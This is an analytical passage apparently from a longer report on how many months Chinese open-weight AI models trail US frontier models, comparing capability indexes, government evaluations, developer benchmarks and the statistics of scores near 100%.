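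The 8-point gap supports the longer figure. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve. At the frontier's average speed of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Four months is a fair estimate of how far an open-weight model trails the closed models it might plausibly equal, but six or seven months better describes how long American developers needed to gain those 8 points.

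Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, perhaps because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks. American companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which the index cannot include.

### Kimi K3 as a worked example

Kimi K3 is the most useful case, because several people measured its lag soon after launch and Epoch AI later gave it a full score. Before K3 had an ECI score, scaling01 estimated one of 158.3 by converting its result on the Artificial Analysis index. After Epoch AI and Moonshot published enough individual results, including GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles, scaling01 used them to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

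That placed K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). K3 came out on 16 July, 161 days after the first and 133 days after the second, so the backward-looking gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3 scored barely above GPT-5.3 Codex, so interpolating between the two models gave a central estimate close to the upper end, which was also 5.3 months after rounding.

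The fitted trend lines gave 6.1 months. The neighbour method depends on when two American models came out, while the trend method compares the two countries' average paths. The results differ if those models were early or late for their level. GPT-5.3 Codex seems to have been late. On Epoch AI's American trend line, the frontier reached its score around 12 January, more than three weeks before its release. Counting from the release makes K3 look closer than counting from the trend line does, and the two methods disagree by about three weeks.

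scaling01 prefers the trend lines because they treat both countries alike and also show whether the gap is growing. Their drawback is that they are slow to register a change. If K3 was the start of faster Chinese progress, a line fitted mostly to older models would hide it, as scaling01 acknowledges. One more strong release on the old schedule would settle little, but two or three that landed well above the Chinese line would show that the line was out of date.

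Epoch AI's later score for K3 is 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The conversion from the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 had discarded, was closer to this score than the preliminary ECI was. K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged, but K3 is now near the middle of it. Interpolation gives a lag of 4.9 months and the American trend line gives 5.1, so the two methods now nearly agree.

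The precision is misleading, however. If K3's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the American models with the closest scores would be Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, from November and December 2025, and the lag would be seven to eight months. At the top of the interval, they would be GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which would cut the lag to about three to four months. This calculation treats the American scores as exact, which they are not, but it shows roughly how precisely a lag of this length can be estimated from one model.

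### Judgements and tests outside the index

Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six, partly because its preliminary score fell exactly on the Chinese ECI trend line. K3 was unusually large, and about as strong as one would expect from a Moonshot model of that size and date. The estimated lag is a little longer than the scores alone suggest because Mowshowitz expects K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, which Moonshot ran at the model's maximum effort setting.

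Mowshowitz also thinks Moonshot is closer in post-training, which teaches a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions, than in pre-training, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same essay, estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. If that is right, a developer can look close on the skills that post-training improves fastest while being further behind in the stage that needs the most computing power.

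Tests of hacking ability provide evidence that does not depend on the ECI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

First, AISI gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

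The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from both tests together, and it applies to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's flagship, V4-Pro, was further behind on long attacks. It did worse on this one than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American model of its time.

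A year earlier, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The narrowing since then is the best evidence against a constant lag, but it covers only one field. AISI considers the network result weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Mowshowitz adds that the best models already solve most of the short tasks, which makes models look more alike. AISI also warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

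Early evidence comes from Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested on the same simulated network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 had completed 11 and the leading American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times. CAISI's record of hacking ability since early 2025 shows both countries improving, with China consistently behind, which fits the view that China is advancing without catching up.

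CAISI's general tests agree fairly well with the ECI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, although in the spring CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind.

### Constant lag or slow decline?

A daily average by calendar year tests the steady-distance view better than any one model does. The next table applies Epoch AI's method to the scores of 1 September 2026, once with the one-point tolerance and once without it, so that an American model counts as better if its score is higher by any amount.

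| Period | Average lag with the one-point tolerance | Average lag without tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 2025 | 4.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 1 January to 1 September 2026 | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |

The lag was clearly not constant over the whole period. It fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, as Chinese developers first matched GPT-4 and then followed OpenAI quickly into reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 was only 34 days behind under the one-point rule, although the nearest American model below it was over four months old. But on the ECI, Chinese models were further behind in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025 under either rule.

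The two countries' best scores have also risen at similar rates. The best Chinese score rose by 11.9 points a year between R1 and Kimi K3. The best American score rose by 13.4 points a year between OpenAI's o1 and Claude Fable 5, the American leaders when R1 and K3 came out. Because R1 came unusually close to the American lead, starting from it understates China's rate, and the underlying rates may be nearly equal. scaling01's fitted lines for individual companies show OpenAI gaining 14.3 points a year and Moonshot 13.8. Z.ai gained somewhat faster, at 16.2, as did Anthropic, at 18.1 even with Mythos Preview excluded.

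The lag could still be shrinking slowly. The trend-line lag fell from 8.3 months in March 2026 to 5.1 in July, AISI found a narrower gap in hacking, and Mowshowitz, who doubts that China has caught up, considered the gap in July the smallest so far. The scores are too uncertain to tell from a few releases whether the lag is constant or shrinking by a month a year. At that rate, though, a five-month lag would take five years to disappear, so the difference would matter little by the end of 2027.

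Comparisons of released models miss what American companies hold back. If these companies always released their models two months late, the true lag would be two months longer than the public one, but its trend would be the same. The trend is misleading only if the delay changes, and scaling01 suspects that it did in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty. Some of the narrowing in the summer of 2026 may therefore have come from slower American releases rather than faster Chinese progress.

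## The view that the gap will widen

People who hold this view argue that American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones, and use it to train larger models and speed up their own research. They also argue that each better model helps to build the next. Chinese developers have kept up partly by using American chips and the outputs of American models, and the United States is trying to block access to both. Most people who expect the gap to widen put today's lag at six to nine months, about the same as those who expect it to stay constant.

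### How a lead could grow

Few people dispute that Chinese labs are short of computing power. In April 2026 Chan testified to Congress that the shortage, caused by export controls and a lack of capital, constrained them, particularly the start-ups. A lab with fewer chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that chip shortages slow the cycle of training, testing and correcting models, and that this and other handicaps make one another worse. Its main example was coding agents, where the American advantage was large and did not appear to be shrinking.

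If AI sped up research equally in both countries, the gap would widen in points but not in months. The lag in months would grow only if Chinese labs got less help from AI than American labs got at the same level of capability. A chip shortage could cause this, because AI agents need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind when AI makes the leader 50% faster and the follower only 20% faster. The second column of the table shows the gap between them in months of work at the old pace.

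| Months since the speed-up | Distance at the old pace | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 months | 5.8 months |
| 6 | 8.8 | 5.9 months | 7.3 months |
| 12 | 10.6 | 7.1 months | 8.8 months |
| 24 | 14.2 | 9.5 months | 11.8 months |

The backward-looking gap shrinks at first, because the follower is now advancing faster than the leader did at the same levels of capability. The gap takes about a year to return to seven months, although the follower falls further behind in capability throughout. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a shorter lag in 2026 would not refute this view. It also shows why the view is hard to test, since the usual measure can wrongly suggest for a year that the follower has gained on the leader.

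Cutting off China's access to American chips and model outputs could, by itself, produce a longer but stable lag. In the earlier model of a steady lag, a follower that covered a twelfth of the remaining distance each month instead of a seventh would slip from seven months behind to twelve and then stay there. The lead would keep growing only if the compounding step also occurred.

### Who expects it

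Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), has made the fullest case for this view. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by CFR in April 2026, he put the American lead at about seven months and wrote that it "may also be widening" as American firms use AI to develop their next models. He wrote that closing the loopholes in export controls could bring a lead "measured in years, not months".

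After Kimi K3 came out in July, McGuire told CFR that China was "not falling further behind" and remained six to eight months behind the United States. Asked whether the United States would maintain or expand its advantage within a year, McGuire still answered "Expand". On this view, K3 is evidence of gaps in the restrictions, because the White House said that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American labs.

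McGuire also campaigns for the restrictions, so the forecast depends partly on Washington taking that advice. In April McGuire treated DeepSeek's weak showing as a sign that export controls were working, and in July treated Moonshot's strong showing as a reason to tighten them. Both readings could be right, but since McGuire's position is compatible with either result, it needs some other test.

Anthropic has a more direct interest, since it competes with the firms it accuses of distillation and lobbies for tighter export controls. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, spoke at the Aspen Security Forum the day before Moonshot announced K3. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that he put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. Anthropic was closing "on the order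 of millions of accounts per week" that were used for distillation. The company knows its own accounts better than any outsider does, but nobody can check the 18-month figure from public data.

A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and recommended penalising those who extract them. It also listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies are adopting Chinese models. A week later, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a clear widening, writing in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, a domestic chip industry that is still maturing and the crackdown on distillation.

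### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The main official evidence comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded, in results published on 1 May, that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held-out tests: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 (a set of abstract puzzles) and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The nine also included CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

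| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
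| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculates the overall score using a simpler version of item response theory than the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each task rather than each benchmark, and uses no slopes. It gives the five fields equal weight and reports ability in Elo-style points. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, so its odds are about three times as high as V4's.

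To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and found that the American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. But DeepSeek itself had estimated a gap of three to six months, which is closer to CAISI's estimate than the charts suggest.

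Many readers concluded from this evaluation that the gap was growing. Brand and Lambert (2026), for example, summarised the result in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* as a gap "becoming wider over time". This idea comes from a chart with a straight trend line for each country's best models. The text says only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. If the American line is steeper, the lag grows in months as well as in points, but the slopes depend on a small number of record-setting models.

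### Evaluations before and after V4

In November 2025, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI did not estimate the lag in months. However, K2 Thinking scored below Claude Opus 4, a model more than five months older, in hacking and software engineering, so the lag in those fields was already more than five months.

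Four benchmarks appear in both evaluations. The next table compares each Chinese model with the best American model tested alongside it.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10.5 points behind | 7 points behind |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.1 points behind | 6 points behind |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 7.6 points behind | 3 points behind |
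| SMT 2025 | 1.3 points ahead | 3 points behind |

The table is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The gap narrowed on two tests and widened on two. The American models in the first column were already three to six months old by November, so the true gap then was probably larger than the table shows.

CAISI's next general evaluation, of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, found a lag of six months, down from eight for V4. The shorter lag may partly reflect the choice of tests. CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest fields, and added a second hacking test. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4's 44%, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%. UK AISI and CAISI's later joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking, so it cannot extend this series.

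### Objections and an independent check

Brand and Lambert argue that three benchmarks account for most of V4's deficit, and the scores support this. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by an average of 35 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by only 4 on the other six benchmarks. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. The three benchmarks carry half the weight of the nine, because hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. Brand and Lambert object to all three because V4 took only part of the hacking test, outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and the ARC-AGI-2 scores use a different method from the public leaderboard.

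All four models scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests, so one should look for a difference on harder tests. Private tests are also useful because developers cannot tune their models to them.

The two critics also think the test setup is too simple. Models get a command line and a fixed token budget, but not the coding software that developers train them to use. Better software might raise both countries' scores without changing the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does, so the critics disagree about what a better test would find.

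V4 may also not have been China's best model. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but the published score table includes no other Chinese model. McGuire thought that Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 performed comparably. Kimi K2.6 had also set the Chinese record on the ECI four days before V4's release, and V4 never beat it. The eight-month figure therefore measures DeepSeek's lag, and China's may have been somewhat shorter.

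CAISI also has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance. The centre took some precautions against bias. It chose the tests for V4 before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. These steps make it unlikely that the centre ran the Chinese models badly or picked tests to get a particular result, but they don't establish that its mix of tests is the right one.

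*How far behind are open models* (2026) offers a check from outside government, using 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each of those thresholds is 4.3 months. The roughly 110 measurements put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models makes almost no difference after July 2024.

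That is close to the eight months for V4, and it suggests that public tests overstate the ability of Chinese models. The paper also finds that the gap has grown since R1, on both private and public tests. But the gap was smallest at R1, so almost any later period would show a wider one. The private-test figure may also be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often use open models through outside providers, which sometimes run them with faults.

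### Results that count against it

Kimi K3 appeared eleven weeks after the V4 evaluation. If the gap were widening, K3 should have been more than eight months behind, but it trailed by about five on the ECI. Mowshowitz answers in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that the lag was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". This is a fair point about capability, and the table of the accelerating leader shows how it could be true. But anyone who had extended the diverging lines of the May chart would still have been wrong about K3.

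Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is harder to explain away because it improved most in agentic coding, where Gradient Flow had seen a lasting American advantage. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 67% on the coding-agent test Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for K3 and ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its gains in science were much smaller. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 38% on Terminal-Bench Science, against 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. In hacking, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held".

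The best recent evidence for a widening gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *Results* lists DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 5.8% in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% on 9 July, so the backward-looking gap, meaning the time since a US model scored at least as well, was only a little over three months. But GPT-6 reached almost 100% on 2 September, which left DeepSeek 94 percentage points behind.

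Some of the top scores come from setups adapted to the model, and V4.1-Flash is not DeepSeek's flagship. ARC Prize had listed no score for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max by 20 November. For now, the test separates OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from all other developers, including the American company xAI, whose Grok 4.7 scored only 10%.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains such jumps differently. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. Each era begins with a research advance at a frontier lab, which widens the gap, and other labs then catch up. If that is right, Chinese models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 should soon rise as they did on earlier tests. A Chinese model that came close to 100% by early April 2027 would be seven months behind GPT-6, no more than the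 historical average lag. If none did so by the end of 2027, the lag on this test would be at least sixteen months.

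## Which tests and which models to compare

In July 2026, different published results put Kimi K3 ahead of every American model, about six weeks behind the best one, five months behind, or more than seven months behind. All of these results are correct. They differ because the tests measured different skills, and K3 was much better at some than at others. The results also exclude models that developers had trained but not released, and American developers probably have more of these than Chinese developers do.

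### Four ways to rank the same models

The table compares four scales that people cite as measures of the gap. Each lag is for the Chinese model with the highest score on that scale in July 2026.

| Scale | What it compares | What decides the weights | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code | Voters' preferences between two models' work | The voters | None (Kimi K3 came first) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine evaluations | The company's choice | 1.2 to 1.6 months (Kimi K3) |
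| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks | A statistical fit | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Kimi K3) |
| CAISI's scale | Individual tasks in several fields | Equal shares for the fields | 6 months (GLM-5.2) |

Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57 on its index, GLM-5.2 at 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index's weight. K3 did best on these tasks, so it looks closer to the frontier on this index than it would on one with more mathematics. The index also does not account for how difficult each benchmark is. scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which is probably what a company choosing an assistant wants to know, but that is not the same as general capability. K3's lag on this index is about six weeks when measured against neighbouring releases, and 2.9 months when measured from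 the two countries' trend lines.

On Arena's front-end coding test, K3 scored 1,679, Claude Fable 5 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,618. The Decoder called this a wide margin. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer K3 to Fable 5 in about 57 of 100 comparisons and to Sol in about 59. That is a clear preference, but the test covers web pages and similar work, where appearance matters a lot. Axios nevertheless wrote, based on Arena's rankings, that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Mowshowitz complained in thezvi that Axios had stated this as fact on the basis of Arena alone.

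The ECI excludes Arena, where K3 has its best result, because the index's method needs scores between 0 and 1. It also includes almost no tests of hacking, where K3 has one of its worst results. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate hacking index, which adds 34 benchmarks. CAISI's scale treats hacking as its own field with a full share of the weight, so a model that is weak at hacking falls further behind there than on the ECI.

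Epoch AI also calculates indexes for software and mathematics. For each, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only that field's benchmarks. American models differ considerably on these indexes. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern across most generations of Claude, although the weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

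Such specialisation affects the national comparison. Suppose one American model scores 160 in software and 154 in mathematics, another scores 154 and 160, and the best Chinese model scores 155 in both. Overall, the Chinese model trails each American one by only two points, but it trails the best American model in each field by five. If American developers specialise and Chinese ones don't, comparing overall scores makes the gap look smaller than it is in individual fields. If only Chinese developers specialised, it would make the gap look larger.

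### Moonshot's 35 benchmarks

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives results on 35 benchmarks. The next table groups them by subject and shows how often K3 beat each of its two main rivals.

| Subject | Benchmarks | K3 beats Claude Fable 5 | K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Agents and office work | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision | 12 | 3 | 6 |
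| Total | 35 | 12 | 19 |

K3 beat Sol on 54% of the benchmarks, but its share would be 46% if the four subjects counted equally. Whether K3 beats Sol overall therefore depends on how many tests of each kind Moonshot chose to run. Five of the tests also appear twice, once with tools such as Python and once without, so the list has fewer distinct tests than entries.

scaling01 noticed what was missing. Moonshot reported no tests of very long texts, hacking, biology or chemistry, no demanding mathematics, and nothing on how many tokens a model uses to reach its answers. The three results for reasoning and knowledge come from only two tests, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Without tools, K3 scored 43.5% on the latter and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

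Moonshot's table seems fairly honest within the subjects it covers. K3 lost on all three of the company's own benchmarks, to Fable 5 on one and to Sol on the other two. Moonshot ran K3 on the programming test DeepSWE with its own coding software, but K3 scored almost the same with the software that the public leaderboard uses (67.5% and 67.3%). On BrowseComp, a test of web research, K3 beat Sol only when it used a technique for condensing long histories. It scored 91.2% with the technique and 90.4% without it, the same as Sol.

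Fable 5's results may understate what Anthropic can build, because the model refuses some requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The results still reflect what customers get, since the same substitution happens for them.

Differences in size and cost also complicate the comparison. scaling01 infers from remarks by Michael Truell, the head of the coding company Cursor, that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, a little over half as many as K3. If so, K3's wins over Opus 4.8 are less impressive as engineering, though just as useful to customers. All of K3's scores come from its maximum effort setting. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 cost about half as much per task as Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office assignments, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. A comparison at equal cost could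 therefore rank the two models differently on different kinds of work.

### How scores draw together near 100%

A benchmark with a maximum score can show convergence where there is none. Suppose two models are always eight ECI points apart, the average distance that Epoch AI found between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. Both improve over several years and take the same benchmark, which has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15. The logistic curve then predicts these scores:

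| Follower's capability | Leader's capability | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 128 | 1.1% | 3.6% | 2 |
| 140 | 148 | 18.2% | 42.6% | 24 |
| 150 | 158 | 50.0% | 76.9% | 27 |
| 160 | 168 | 81.8% | 93.7% | 12 |
| 170 | 178 | 95.3% | 98.5% | 3 |
| 180 | 188 | 98.9% | 99.7% | 1 |

The follower seems to start level with the leader, fall far behind and then catch up, although the gap in capability never changes. The leader's odds of a right answer are 3.3 times the follower's in every row. In the last row, the follower still makes more than three times as many mistakes as the leader, but both make so few that their scores look equal. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data, where models with a wide range of capabilities get nearly the same score at either end of a benchmark.

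Several rows of Moonshot's table are in this region. On GPQA Diamond, all six models, including the much weaker GLM-5.2, scored between 91.0% and 94.1%. On MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, Fable 5 scored 98.6% with Python and K3 scored 97.8%. K3 made over 50% more mistakes, although the scores are only 0.8 percentage points apart. Even this difference may mean little, since a few faulty questions would be enough to explain it.

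The ceiling does not explain every small gap. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3% comes from LiveBench scores of 81.1 and 83.4. At those scores the logistic curve is still nearly 60% as steep as at its midpoint, so DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash really was close to the leading Anthropic model on that test.

Gundlach and colleagues developed a theory of this effect in 2025. They compared frontier models, whose developers spend exponentially more on training each year, with "meek" models, whose developers spend the same amount each year. Better chips and algorithms help both, so the meek models also improve, but more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues showed that in the long run the two kinds converge, both on benchmarks with a maximum score and on validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on.

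Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that this conclusion depends on the measure. Let C be effective training compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and algorithms, and let P(C) be the score it produces. The leader's compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, both starting from C₀. A measure is "meek" if, whenever b > a > 1,

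P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years t grows

and "mighty" if the difference persists. Every measure with a maximum is meek, because both models approach the same limit. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided its growth is reasonably regular. This is extremely slow. A measure proportional to log C is far above that limit, and the gap on it is

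k log(bᵗC₀) − k log(aᵗC₀) = k t (log b − log a)

which grows every year without end. The ECI appears to be roughly of this kind, since Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that its scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Two models could therefore converge on every benchmark that goes into the ECI and still move apart on the ECI itself.

Both measures may be accurate, and which one to use depends on what people need. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 / ε. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right can complete about 138. An engineer who checks the code after every step will hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a whole project can give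 the better model twice as much work.

This work is more a warning about percentages than a forecast. It describes the very long run. On a measure with a maximum, the gap usually widens before it narrows, so it could be doing either in 2027. The work also compares growing budgets with fixed ones, but Chinese developers' budgets are growing. It assumes that everyone benefits from new algorithms, which would be less true if American developers kept more of them secret.

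### Harder tests

Scores do not bunch near 100% on tests that the best models still frequently fail. The next table adds two such tests to three results from Moonshot's list. Odds are the score divided by the difference between 100% and the score, so a score of 75% means odds of three to one. The last column divides the American model's odds by K3's.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American score | Ratio of odds |
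|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5% | 94.1% | 1.1 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5% | 73.0% | 1.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert knowledge) | 43.5% | 53.3% | 1.5 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 32.2% | 76.2% | 6.7 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% | about 14 |

Using odds removes the compression near 100%, but benchmarks also differ in slope. On a steep benchmark, a small difference in capability produces a large odds ratio. Epoch AI puts K3 about five points below Fable 5. For five points to produce an odds ratio of 14, a benchmark would need a slope of about 0.5, and the frontier score on it would rise from 10% to 90% in roughly seven months. Scores sometimes do rise that fast, so the mathematics result need not mean that K3 was unusually bad at the subject. It does show that a model some months behind another can fail most of the problems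 on a test when the other solves nearly all of them.

The lag in mathematics was also long. According to scaling01, K3 scored lower on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

The hacking result comes from the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI. ExploitBench contains 41 weaknesses found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Models earn credit for each stage they reach in turning a weakness into a working attack, and the most serious stage is taking control of the target. K3 never took control, while the most capable American models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The Decoder reports scores of 32.2% for K3, 76.2% for the American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, so K3 was much closer to GLM-5.2, the previous Chinese leader, than to the American models.

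Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes ran only a selection of their tests, and K3's overall hacking score rests on this one benchmark. They also tested the American models with safeguards off. That is the right way to compare what the two countries can build, but the public gets American models with safeguards on, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Informal tests that Mowshowitz collected gave conflicting results. One private test put K3 at about the level of GPT-5.5, while a security researcher found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of their own tests. The weakness also did not last long, since AISI later assessed K3.1 Pro as comparable to Claude Mythos 5.

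The ceiling table also gives some reason for caution about V4.1-Flash's 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, still the latest Chinese result on that test. A score that low is a poor guide to how much better a model must become before its score starts to rise quickly. GPT-5.6 scored only slightly higher than V4.1-Flash less than two months before GPT-6 came close to 100%.

The comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks found longer lags on private tests than on public ones, but K3's results do not fit that pattern well. K3 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, but came second on AA-Briefcase, which is entirely private. Its AA-Briefcase rating was 1,543 against Fable 5's 1,574, a gap that implies Fable 5 would win only about 54 times in 100. K3 also beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, although Fable 5 refused most of the questions. K3's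 results seem to have depended more on the field and difficulty of the test than on whether the questions were private.

### Whether programming matters most

Someone who thinks the gap is a few weeks can accept all of these results and still argue that programming matters more than the other skills. Many companies first put AI agents to work on software, and AI also speeds up its own development through programming. scaling01, who thinks China is clearly behind overall, agrees that K3's coding was comparable to the American frontier's and that very strong AI programmers would be a huge strategic advantage.

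The best example is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Every experiment with a new model design needs them, and slow kernels waste chip time, so for developers with few chips, skill at writing them may matter more than a high score in mathematics. On KernelBench, K3 and Fable 5 tied for first. In Moonshot's own test, which gave each model up to 24 hours to complete four kernel tasks, K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Sol or Opus 4.8. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work in the last stages of development.

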